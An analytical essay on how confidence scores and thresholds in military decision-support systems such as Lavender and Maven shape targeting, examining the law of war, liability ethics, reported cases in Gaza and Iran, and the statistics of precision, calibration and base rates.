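# Intention and foreseen harm when machine confidence scores guide targeting decisions

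## How machine scores are used to choose targets

Armed forces use software to help decide whom and what to attack. Some of this software gives each person, building or vehicle in an area a confidence score, a number expressing how strongly the system rates it as a target. People set a threshold, and anyone or anything that scores above it becomes a candidate for attack. Every such system makes errors, so some of the people it marks are civilians, and whoever sets the threshold can often know in advance roughly how many. Philosophers and lawyers have long distinguished killing civilians on purpose from killing them as a foreseen side effect of attacking something else. Deaths that follow from a known error rate are hard to place in either category, and how they are classified affects whether anything can justify them and who is responsible for them.

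### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions to people, who make the formal decision. An autonomous weapon, once someone has switched it on, finds, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, compare the consequences of errors in the two systems. An autonomous weapon that classifies a civilian as a combatant attacks him unless something prevents it, whereas the same error in a decision-support system harms him only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

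The distinction between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons can be unclear in practice. The American Patriot missile system uses the same hardware in its manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage the target the system has selected, and its "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun also warn that a decision-support system can effectively become an autonomous weapon if its operators approve whatever it recommends. A person still formally makes the decision, which matters legally, but no longer screens out any of the system's recommendations.

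Neither kind of system has to involve AI. Some writers class land mines as autonomous weapons, and armies have used computerised decision aids for decades. Many of these aids are simple programs that apply fixed rules, for example to calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer systems extract statistical patterns from large datasets, so there may be no written rule that explains why a particular person scores high. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) groups these newer systems by whether they describe data, predict something from it, or prescribe an action. One system can both predict and prescribe, for example by scoring people for likely membership of an armed group and then recommending a strike.

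An early example is Skynet, a program of the US National Security Agency. It reportedly collected records from Pakistan's mobile phone network, analysed people's daily travel and contacts, and gave each person a score, with high scores for suspected couriers of terrorist groups. Such scores fed into drone strikes, though Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that the scores were probably only one part of how the Americans identified targets. The better-known systems today are Israel's Lavender and the Pentagon's Maven. Nadibaidze and colleagues are also wary of the word "support" for such systems, because it implies that the software improves its users' judgement, and sometimes the software seems to worsen it.

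### From a phone signal to a strike

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* follows a fictional man through a process of this kind. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm in war, wrote the story as a warning, so nearly everything in it goes badly. But the order of events is realistic and fits the cycle that Blanchard and Bruun condense from published military doctrine, in which a force sets its goals, identifies targets and the means of attacking them, carries out the attack, and assesses the result.

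Two neighbouring countries are at war, and the army of one is watching a town in the other from which attacks have come. People have already decided, among other things, what the campaign is for and which places deserve attention. Algorithms that compare satellite images then flag twelve sites of unusual activity in a month, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The army draws a virtual fence around the building and tracks every phone that crosses it. One phone enters and, shortly afterwards, sends a text message, which software translates as "launching soon". The analyst on shift does not speak the dialect and the duty translator is unavailable, so nobody checks the translation, and it triggers an emergency procedure. Telecoms records link the phone's SIM card to a thirty-year-old man named Christo.

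The army's software scores the town's residents from 1 to 10 for their likelihood of belonging to the enemy army, using call records, social media connections and facial recognition cameras. One resident, Christo, scores seven. Scores can rank people sensibly without being probabilities, so a seven need not mean a 70 per cent chance that he is a soldier.

The system classifies everyone who scores seven or above as a member of the enemy army. With a threshold of eight, it would have classified Christo as a civilian. The machine computes the score, but a person chooses the threshold, and in a case like this one they choose it beforehand, for a whole population, without any particular man in mind. Raising or lowering the threshold changes how many people the system marks and also its precision, the share of marked people who are fighters.

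The analyst then has three minutes to check the rating. The file shows that about 20 per cent of Christo's Instagram followers and 30 per cent of his Facebook connections belong to the enemy army, that he phoned members of it six times in two weeks, and that street cameras hacked by the watching army picked him up three times near one of the enemy's main bases. Two of his Facebook posts, in machine translation, seem to endorse the enemy army's actions. A soldier would leave traces like these, but so would a soldier's brother or a man who delivers bread to the base. The analyst skips the remaining evidence and confirms the rating. Airwars blames the time limit and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. More time would have helped, but only up to a point. The file consists of the same material from which the software computed the score, so even an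 analyst who read all of it carefully would have no independent evidence to check the score against.

Command signs off and sends a surveillance drone to locate the target. This step adds another source of error, since a system that tracks a phone finds whoever is carrying it. The drone's camera shows a truck arriving at the community centre, then two more, and four people loading what the software identifies as boxes or crates. The software classifies the four as males of military age from their size and gait. The analyst concludes that the cargo is probably connected with the recent attacks and urgently recommends a strike before the convoy leaves. At that point the army has a score for one man, but it has classified the people on the screen only by their size and gait.

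If the commander agrees, someone has to choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians, and software can help with both. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe systems that propose an "optimal" weapon based on the location, the effectiveness of the available weapons, the likely civilian damage and the force's own rules on when it may fire. For the casualty estimate, software calculates an expected number of civilians killed or injured. People decide whether that number is acceptable, sometimes by comparing it with a limit their superiors set in advance. The estimate can be wrong if the information about who is nearby is wrong. It also assumes that the target is a fighter, so it does not check whether he has been misidentified as one.

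A person then authorises the strike. Afterwards analysts study images of the site, again with the help of software, and report what the attack destroyed and whether it worked. They can discover at this stage that the dead man was a civilian, but only if somebody looks into who he was. If they list him as a fighter because his score was seven, the record will not show the error, and the false entry may later be used as an example of a fighter's data.

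Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 per cent of the work of targeting. By the time an officer gives final approval, therefore, other people using software have mostly settled the choice of target.

### The legal rules

According to Blanchard and Bruun, states broadly agree that the law of war allows people to rely on automated tools, within limits, and that people remain responsible for legal judgements. Those people must apply the rules in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and covers wars between states.

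The basic rule is distinction. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants at all times and to direct their operations only against military objectives. A civilian loses this protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting. Christo's posts would not make him a lawful target even if they were translated perfectly and he meant them.

An attack can kill civilians without violating the rule of distinction. Article 51(5)(b), the rule of proportionality, covers civilians harmed in an attack on something else, and forbids the attack if the expected harm to them would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The treaty sets no numerical threshold for "excessive". Both the harm and the advantage are judged by what the attacker could expect beforehand, so a strike does not break the rule merely because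 it turns out worse than anyone had reason to foresee.

Article 57 also requires precautions, and assigns the main ones to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not a civilian, and choose weapons and methods that minimize incidental harm. Anyone who learns during the operation that the target is not military must cancel or suspend the attack. The three-minute review in the Airwars story is therefore a legal matter as well as a practical one, because the army had a duty to wait for the translator if waiting was feasible.

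Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the protocol, though Human Rights First, an American advocacy group, says nearly all other states have adopted it. Both countries are still bound by the three rules, because the rules are also part of customary international law. Customary law arises from a general and consistent practice that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation, according to the definition James Schoettler quotes in the Lieber Institute's *The July 2023 Revision of the DoD Law of War Manual* (2024). Customary law binds even states that never signed the treaty, except those that persistently objected while the rule was forming.

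It is less clear how much of the protocol each government accepts as custom. A United Nations commission on the 2014 war in Gaza, whose report appears in the ICRC's *Israel/Palestine, Operation Protective Edge*, recorded that Israel accepts some of the provisions as accurately stating custom. *The Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities in Additional Protocol I*, a survey of official American documents, found no single authoritative list of the provisions the United States accepts. The Pentagon also changed its position in 2023, after long denying that custom requires an attacker to presume, in case of doubt, that a person is a civilian. Neither government denies being bound by the three rules, so arguments about scoring systems are mostly about what those rules require.

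### Liability to be killed

Whether an attack wrongs the person it kills is a separate question from whether it is lawful. Philosophers discuss the moral question in terms of liability. A person is liable to be killed if he has lost his moral right not to be killed, through his own conduct or, on some views, his status. This sense of liability is unrelated to legal liability for damages.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the idea with a murderous attacker whose victim can survive only by killing him. Killing him saves one life but ends another, so no greater good justifies it. It is permissible because the attacker, in those circumstances, has no right not to be killed. He has no grounds for complaint, nobody owes him compensation, and he may not fight back. By contrast, a person harmed as the lesser evil, say to save many others, still has his right even though the greater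 good overrides it. This accounts for the widespread feeling that he is owed something afterwards.

In traditional just war theory, people are liable to attack if they pose a threat. *The Traditional Theory of the Just War* quotes the philosopher Thomas Nagel's remark that "innocent" here means "currently harmless", as opposed to "doing harm". Combatants on both sides threaten others and so lose their immunity, whatever they are fighting for. Revisionists, of whom Jeff McMahan is the best known, reply that a soldier defending a just cause has done nothing to forfeit his rights.

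That quarrel is mainly about soldiers, and there is much less disagreement about civilians. McMahan, in *Comment on "Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War"*, notes that war almost inevitably kills civilians and that Seth Lazar, the philosopher he is discussing, accepts that few if any of them are liable to be killed. Anyone defending an actual war therefore has to explain how it can be permissible to kill people who have kept their right not to be killed.

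A high score does not take that right away. If Christo is an ordinary civilian, his score of seven reflects the data about him and how the software processes it, and he has the same right he would have with a score of two. The officer who believed the score may have an excuse, perhaps a good one, but the officer's belief is not something Christo did, so it does not affect his right.

### The misidentified target and the bystander

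Suppose the army strikes Christo, a civilian, at home, and the explosion also kills a woman in the next flat. Neither was liable to be killed. Christo is a misidentified target, a civilian whom the attackers struck because they took him for a fighter. The woman is a bystander. The attackers did not aim at her, and they may have known she was a civilian and counted her in their estimate.

The death of a bystander in a strike raises the question of proportionality. The death of a civilian mistaken for a target raises distinction first, along with the duty to verify, and was never included in the estimate of expected civilian harm. The standard example of a foreseen civilian death, in which a bomber pilot destroys a munitions factory knowing that people living beside it will die, concerns bystanders. Setting the confidence threshold too low mainly increases the number of civilians mistaken for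 targets, although each mistaken strike can kill bystanders too.

Whether a victim is a misidentified target or a bystander can depend on what the attackers were attacking. Suppose one of the four people loading crates at the community centre is a driver hired for the afternoon. If the officers fire at the four because they take them for soldiers, the driver is a misidentified target. If they fire at the crates and regard the people as civilians who happen to be nearby, he is a bystander. The same missile kills him in either case, and the officers may never have decided among themselves which attack they were making.

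## What has been reported about scoring systems in Gaza and Iran

The fullest public account of officers choosing and then changing a threshold concerns Israel's Lavender. Almost all of it comes from one investigation, Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), published that April by the Israeli sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. Abraham interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and worked with AI to produce targets. The Guardian also covered the story, but +972 had shared the officers' accounts with it (Fortune, 2024), so its coverage relies on the same witnesses. The Israeli army denies much of what the officers said. The public record is thinner for Maven, which the United States used in its 2026 war with Iran, and much of it concerns a single strike on a school.

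### What the six officers described

In Israel's earlier wars, according to the officers, a "human target" was a senior commander whom the army could bomb at home even with civilians around him. Staff checked the evidence of each commander's rank, found his address and established when he was there. After Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel on 7 October 2023, the army extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing. The list grew from a few dozen names to tens of thousands, including junior men whom Israel had not routinely tracked.

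Lavender supplied the names by rating almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, based on their resemblance to known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The commander of Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, had described a very similar machine in a 2021 book. He wrote that a person's rating could rise for sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months or moving house often. These are weak signs in a war zone. People who flee a bombardment change address, and one of Abraham's sources said that Palestinians change phones all the time in wartime.

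At first officers used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people it had marked, and found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The army then gave officers general approval to adopt Lavender's lists. The sources said that from then on they had to treat a marked name more or less as an order, and did not have to ask why the software had chosen it or look at the underlying intelligence. One source told Abraham that "mistakes were treated statistically." If this is accurate, the army knew the error rate when it approved the lists.

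Four of the six officers said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people as potential targets. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that this was the peak, and that the number kept changing because it depended on "where you set the bar". The figure does not show how many of these people the army attacked.

B. also said the threshold moved because superiors shouted at the staff for more targets. On days when too few people had a high enough rating, "we attacked at a lower threshold". At times the army also defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the software then began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. He thought this made the software more likely to pick out civilians by mistake.

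The officers said that the only identity check before a strike on a junior target was whether the person was a man. The army assumed that a woman on the list was an error, because the armed wings have no women. B. spent about 20 seconds on each name, dozens of times a day, and felt that he contributed nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Checking only that a target is male cannot reveal that he is a civilian. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant gave his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man, and the army then bombed that man at home with his family.

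In *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, +972 Magazine itself stressed that Israel was not relying on fully autonomous weapons. But as the officers described it, Lavender came close to the case Blanchard and Bruun warn about, in which operators approve whatever a decision-support system recommends.

B. still defended the method. He said that everyone in the unit had lost people on 7 October, and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another officer argued that verifying a junior militant was not worth the staff time, so one had to accept the margin of error "and to live with it". Unlike B., who was making a claim about accuracy, this officer was concerned with staff time and would presumably have accepted some loss of accuracy to save it.

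### From a name to a house

Once Lavender had marked a man, other software located him. Several programs, including one called Where's Daddy?, tracked thousands of people at once and alerted a targeting officer when one of them entered his family home. The officers said that the army attacked people at home, usually at night, partly because they were easiest to find there. On several occasions the army bombed a house when the man was not inside, because nobody had checked in real time. One source told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative, on a day when attacks had slowed, and said that "in retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made."

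Human Rights Watch (2024) confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with the function of Where's Daddy? but could not confirm how it works. The organization also could not document when or where the military used any of these tools, or how far officers combined them with other intelligence.

Three of Abraham's sources said that the army killed junior militants only with unguided bombs, to save the more expensive guided ones. These bombs usually destroyed the whole house, so the army fixed in advance how many bystanders officers could kill. One source said the limit was up to 20 for each junior militant, and another said up to 15. A., who served in a target operation room, said that the limit applied regardless of the man's importance and that individual cases were not weighed. B. remembered the limit changing from 15 in the first week to five, which made attacks difficult because officers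 could not strike when a whole family was present, and then rising again. The sources said that the army several times authorised killing more than 100 civilians in order to kill a battalion or brigade commander.

A casualty limit depends on an accurate count of the people in the building. B. said that in the first week staff did not really count them, since they could not tell who was at home. Human Rights Watch later found data that the army had apparently published by mistake in the source code of its evacuation website. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and seemed to be for monitoring the evacuation and projecting how many civilians an attack in each block would harm. Its population figures matched ten-year-old census data. Human Rights Watch could not definitively confirm where the data came from or what the army did with it.

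The Gospel, a separate system, marks buildings. According to media reports collected by Human Rights Watch, its targets include tunnels and other military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets". Current and former intelligence analysts describe power targets as civilian structures that the army attacks to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas. Less is known about how the Gospel works than about Lavender. A family home on the Gospel's list raises a different problem from a name on Lavender's, because the software may be right about who lives there and the building may still be civilian.

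### The Israeli denial

The Israeli army gave its fullest answer in a statement that the Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024). The army denies using AI to identify members of terrorist groups or to estimate who might be one. It says Lavender is "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and is not a list of confirmed operatives whom it may attack. It also says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the directives' further restrictions.

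The army says that its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target, that it does not make these assessments by category, and that it does not strike when the expected harm is excessive. It describes unguided bombs as standard weaponry in developed militaries and says that its aircraft release them at a calculated point for accuracy. It also says that the clear majority of its munitions are precision-guided. It accuses Hamas of systematically using civilians as human shields and "outright rejects" the claim that the army had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

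Much of the statement is about what the rules require, while the six officers described what people did in the first weeks of the war. A directive that requires an independent examination is not evidence that the examination took place. The army also makes a factual claim about its software, but that claim is hard to reconcile with what one of its own officers said before the war. In February 2023 the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200 gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University about a tool "for finding new terrorists", which he said the army had first used in Gaza in 2021. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, though he added that people make the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes that the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The lecture shows that the army had a tool for rating people, with a threshold that people set, but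 not how officers used it after October 2023.

### An attempt to reconcile the two accounts

In *Expedient or Reckless?*, the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott argued that the army and the officers could both be mostly right. The army correctly describes the purpose of its tools and how its targeting process is supposed to work, and the officers describe what happened to both under the pressure of the war. In his account, Lavender began as an aid to analysts, something like a specialised search engine, and became a way of validating targets. He notes that the army did not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews. He also reports the contrary view of two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who say that such tools are only a "very preliminary" part of the process, and that legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then examine the recommendations in a "target room".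 Mimran says that they sometimes reject them.

Elliott's main evidence for haste is the Israeli air force's announcement that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its campaign, or 36 an hour. He guesses that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty for targeting at any one time, and doubts that they could have reviewed targets carefully at that rate. This is a fair reason to doubt the care taken in the opening bombardment. It is much weaker evidence about Lavender, because the officers say the army gave general approval to Lavender's lists well after those 100 hours.

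In the comments under the article, Brian Cox, an academic and former American military lawyer, objected to nearly all of it. He wrote that a lawyer need not review every target file, because commanders and their staff are trained to apply the law themselves. He had reviewed thousands of such files and several times averted a strike that would have killed civilians, but he regarded having a lawyer review every file as a best practice that large-scale combat does not always allow. He also rejected Elliott's view that a "firewall" should separate the intelligence staff who develop targets from the operations staff who choose the weapons. In his experience, the two work closely together for good reason, and separating them would put civilians at greater risk. He thought it equally reasonable to conclude that the army cares about the law and uses technology to comply with it.

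Cox's most serious complaint was that Elliott accused an army of widespread crimes on the word of unnamed people whose reliability he couldn't judge. No court, Cox argued, would convict anyone on that basis. Elliott replied that people with such information have good reasons to stay anonymous, that he trusted the publications' methods, and that the army's own statements matched many of the facts. He also noted that Israel cites legal review as proof that its air strikes are lawful, so it is fair to ask how much review there was.

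Cox is right about the standard of proof for a crime, but that standard does not make the officers' accounts worthless, and his more favourable interpretation is not based on better access to the facts. Elliott's corroboration is limited, because the army's statements confirm only that some tool exists and that the army struck targets quickly. They do not establish how carefully analysts checked Lavender's names. Four officers gave the figure of 37,000 and three spoke about unguided bombs, but only B. described the lowered threshold, which matters a great deal for questions of intention.

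Nobody outside the Israeli army has been able to verify the officers' description of Lavender. When the story appeared, a White House spokesman said the United States had not verified it, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, says that outsiders cannot fully judge whether the claims are true without full access to the army's systems. Arguments about Lavender are therefore best framed as what would follow if the officers' description is correct.

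### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began their attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. Michael Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior American officials acknowledged that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify high-priority targets and to help choose the weapons for attacking them. Maven is a decision-support system from Palantir that combines data from many sources. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes it as the Pentagon's core automation technology for targeting. Officers can plan a strike in it by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

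The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Maven incorporated Anthropic's language model Claude and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. American officials described a more modest role for Claude in the Oman Observer, saying that it does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. The two descriptions may differ less than they seem, since a point of interest can become a target as soon as an officer accepts it.

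There seems to be no public evidence that Maven uses a numerical threshold. Published accounts describe a system that merges data, suggests sites and speeds up planning. It may well compute scores to do this, but the accounts include nothing like B.'s story of officers lowering the threshold on a day with few targets, or the sample that gave Lavender's users an error rate, so what is known about Lavender should not be assumed to apply to Maven.

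### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Early reports, including one in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), put the dead at 175 or more, many of them young children. A United Nations fact-finding mission later counted 157. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval installation and had once been inside its perimeter. An Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, shows that a wall appeared between them between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website.

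The evidence that an American missile hit the school is strong. Zachary Cohen's sources said, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that the first two stages of the military's routine damage assessment indicated American responsibility within a week. The New York Times reported on 11 March that a military investigation had reached the same conclusion in its preliminary findings. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, said in March that the matter was still under investigation and that "we never target civilians". More than 120 days after the strike, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings, the Associated Press reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

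The leaks mostly agree that the underlying mistake was out-of-date American records. An analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen and the military's computer systems did not share the information, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the Pentagon's target-development platform itself contained such alerts, which would have given its users a reason to stop and check.

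AI's part in the error is less clear. In March, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target. Officials close to the investigation said that month that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, and Semafor's sources blamed people. But in September, according to a summary in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026), Bloomberg reported that an internal Pentagon inquiry had listed excessive trust in AI among the causes, along with old intelligence and late updates to satellite images. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

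These reports can all be true. Software that works from a record listing a school as a naval facility may recommend the school, and an officer who trusts the recommendation will repeat the record's mistake. It is harder to tell whether Maven made a difference. The United States had already classified the building as military, so planners might have chosen it without AI, and no published finding shows who examined the recommendation or for how long.

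Outside bodies have reached conclusions before the Pentagon. Human Rights Watch (2026) said in March that the preliminary findings showed a violation of the laws of war, even if nobody had meant to hit a school, because the military had plainly not taken all feasible precautions. On 17 September the United Nations mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strikes on the school and on a sports facility, and that both were war crimes, according to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026).

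Common Dreams (2026) reported on 15 October that the Pentagon planned to withhold its own report until after the November midterm elections. Eight days later, retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision to strike. The inquiry was still unpublished then, and the role of AI was unresolved.

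## What a threshold and an error rate mean

Intelligence staff checked a sample of Lavender's names by hand and found 90 per cent of them correct, an error rate of 10 per cent. Commentators have used that rate to estimate how many civilians the army marked. The rate's meaning depends on the kind of error the staff counted and the threshold in use at the time.

### Scores and probabilities

A score of 90 out of 100 means a 90 per cent chance of being a fighter only if the system is calibrated. In a calibrated system, 90 per cent of the people who score 90 are fighters, 40 per cent of those who score 40 are, and so on. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) gives a medical example: if a calibrated classifier assigns a group of people a 30 per cent chance of a disease, 30 per cent of them have it. Calibration alone does not make a system useful. If 3 per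 cent of a population are fighters, a program that gives everyone a score of 3 is perfectly calibrated but does not help identify them.

The way most classifiers compute their scores does not guarantee calibration. A neural network usually produces raw numbers of any size. A final step, often the softmax function, exponentiates these numbers and divides each result by their total, which gives values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. These values obey the basic rules of probability, as *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) explains, but they need not match how often the network is right. In that paper's example, an image classifier was overconfident, giving scores too close to 0 and 1.

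Engineers can correct for this by using cases whose true answers they know to measure how often each score is right, then adjusting the scores to match. But the correction assumes that new cases come from the same population as the old ones, and *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) notes that the standard methods work poorly when they don't.

War changes populations quickly. On 13 October 2023 the Israeli army ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south. If Lavender used changes of address, as the Unit 8200 commander's book suggested such a system could, many civilians' ratings would have risen because they obeyed the order. Officers might not notice this problem from the system's successes, because calibration can degrade even where accuracy partly holds up, according to research cited in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026).

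In a 2021 US Air Force case, an experimental program had been trained to recognise a single missile from a sensor with an oblique view. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson said in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* that the program was right about 25 per cent of the time, although its confidence score was 90 per cent. He blamed the training data. An officer who saw only the scores would not have known that the program was usually wrong.

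There is no public evidence on whether a Lavender rating of 90 ever corresponded to a 90 per cent chance that the person was a militant. The officers did not strictly need it to, because a threshold works on any score that tends to rank militants above civilians, provided somebody finds out by other means how many of the people above the threshold are civilians.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army scores the 1,000,000 adults of a territory, of whom 30,000 are fighters. With a strict threshold, the system marks 21,000 fighters and 2,328 civilians. Its precision is 21,000 divided by 23,328, or 90 per cent. The commanders want more targets, so they lower the threshold, and the system now marks 24,000 fighters and 7,760 civilians.

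| | Fighters | Civilians | Share who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked at the strict threshold | 21,000 | 2,328 | 90% |
| Marked at the looser threshold | 24,000 | 7,760 | 76% |
| Added by the change | 3,000 | 5,432 | 36% |

The commanders were deciding whether to add 8,432 people to the list, and nearly two-thirds of those people are civilians. The fall in overall precision from 90 to 76 per cent may make the addition seem tolerable for the sake of 3,000 more fighters, but the overall figure stays fairly high only because it includes the 21,000 fighters whom the system had already marked.

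The added people matter even more once an army has worked through its strict list, as on the days without targets that B. described to Abraham. On such a day in the invented example, everyone newly available to attack is one of the 8,432. That day's list has a precision of 36 per cent, although an officer could truthfully report 76 per cent for the whole system.

Precision need not fall so steeply. If a system separates fighters from civilians well, an army can lower the threshold somewhat and lose little precision. The people this adds will still usually be less likely to be fighters than those above the old threshold. With calibrated scores, officers could estimate the loss in advance, because lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 would add people whose chance of being fighters was between 70 and 80 per cent. Without calibration, somebody has to check a sample of the added people to estimate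 how many are fighters.

The strict threshold also causes the army to miss more fighters, 9,000 compared with 6,000 under the looser one, and some of the fighters it misses will go on to kill people. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, describes the same trade-off in facial recognition, where a higher threshold produces fewer false matches and more missed ones. Reducing both errors at once requires a better system or better information about each person.

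### Two meanings of "10 per cent error"

At the strict threshold, 10 per cent of the people the system marks are civilians. It wrongly marks 2,328 of all 970,000 civilians, which is a false-positive rate of 0.24 per cent. People could reasonably call either percentage the system's error rate.

Now suppose that the false-positive rate is 10 per cent. The system then marks 97,000 civilians as fighters. Even if it also finds 27,000 of the 30,000 fighters, its precision is only 22 per cent, so almost four in five people on the list are civilians. A "10 per cent error rate" can therefore describe a list made up mostly of fighters or mostly of civilians.

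The difference comes from the base rate, the share of fighters in the population. Civilians here outnumber fighters by about 32 to 1, so a small fraction of the civilians can be more people than a large fraction of the fighters. People often overlook the base rate. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) discusses a classic question about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. If the test detects every real case, then out of 1,000 people, the one who is ill and about 50 who are healthy will test positive. A person who tests positive therefore has roughly a 2 per cent chance of having the disease.

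Specialists make the mistake too. A paper warned computer intrusion researchers about it in 2000, but in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) of the US Army Research Laboratory found that the field still had no clear idea of what a "low" false alarm rate was.

Skynet, the American program that scored phone users in Pakistan, could have wrongly marked some 99,000 innocent people despite a low false-positive rate. According to the 2012 slides in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), one version wrongly marked 0.18 per cent of non-targets at a threshold that missed half of the couriers. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) applied that rate to the roughly 55 million phones the National Security Agency was scanning to get the figure of 99,000. If 1,000 of those phones had belonged to couriers, the program would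 have found 500 of them, about one in 200 of the people it marked. A later version lowered the false-positive rate to 0.008 per cent. On the same assumption, about one marked person in ten would have been a courier. One of the highest scores went to a phone that apparently belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who often travelled to conflict zones for his work. The slides do not link these scores to particular strikes.

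Andersin rightly says that an error rate means little without the size of the population, though the article's example gives 0.1 per cent of 200,000 people as 2,000, when it is 200. Andersin also cites a report that put the average "false recognition rate" of British police cameras at 95 per cent. Presumably this means that 95 per cent of the matches were wrong, since nobody would have kept using cameras that wrongly matched 95 per cent of passers-by.

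The word "accuracy" in Abraham's report can also mislead, because it often means the share of all the system's classifications that are correct. In the invented population, a program that marked nobody would be 97 per cent accurate.

The reports on Lavender clearly support the reading that about 10 per cent of the people it marked were errors. Staff drew their sample from people Lavender had already marked. Such a sample can measure precision, but to measure the false-positive rate they would have had to check civilians in general. The totals also support this reading. Lavender reportedly rated most of Gaza's 2.3 million people, so a false-positive rate of 10 per cent would have produced well over 100,000 wrongly marked civilians, but the whole list peaked at 37,000 people. RUSI also describes the figure as a 10 per cent "misidentification rate".

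### Learning without confirmed civilians

The army needed to check names by hand because the data used to train such a system may not reveal its precision. Human Rights Watch infers from the Unit 8200 officer's 2023 lecture that the tool he described used positive-unlabelled learning. Such a system learns from a group of people already listed as militants and a much larger group whose status is unknown, with no confirmed civilians. Andersin writes in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* that Lavender instead used supervised learning, in which the training examples normally include both militants and civilians. Human Rights Watch's inference has the firmer basis because it starts from an officer's own description, but he may have been describing a related tool rather than Lavender.

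The simplest approach is to treat everyone who is not on the list as a civilian. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled data*, explain what the scores then mean. The system estimates how likely a person is to be on the list, which is a different thing from how likely he is to be a fighter. If the list is a random selection of all fighters, and c is the share of fighters on it, then

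chance of being on the list = c × chance of being a fighter.

Since c is the same for everyone, the ranking is still correct. Dividing a score by c turns it into a probability, but calculating c requires knowing how many fighters there are. Suppose the army has listed 6,000 people. If there are 30,000 fighters, c is 0.2, and a man with a raw score of 0.18 has a 90 per cent chance of being a fighter. If there are only 15,000, c is 0.4, and the same score means a 45 per cent chance. The army cannot tell from the training data which total is right, because an unlisted person may be either a civilian or a fighter it has never identified.

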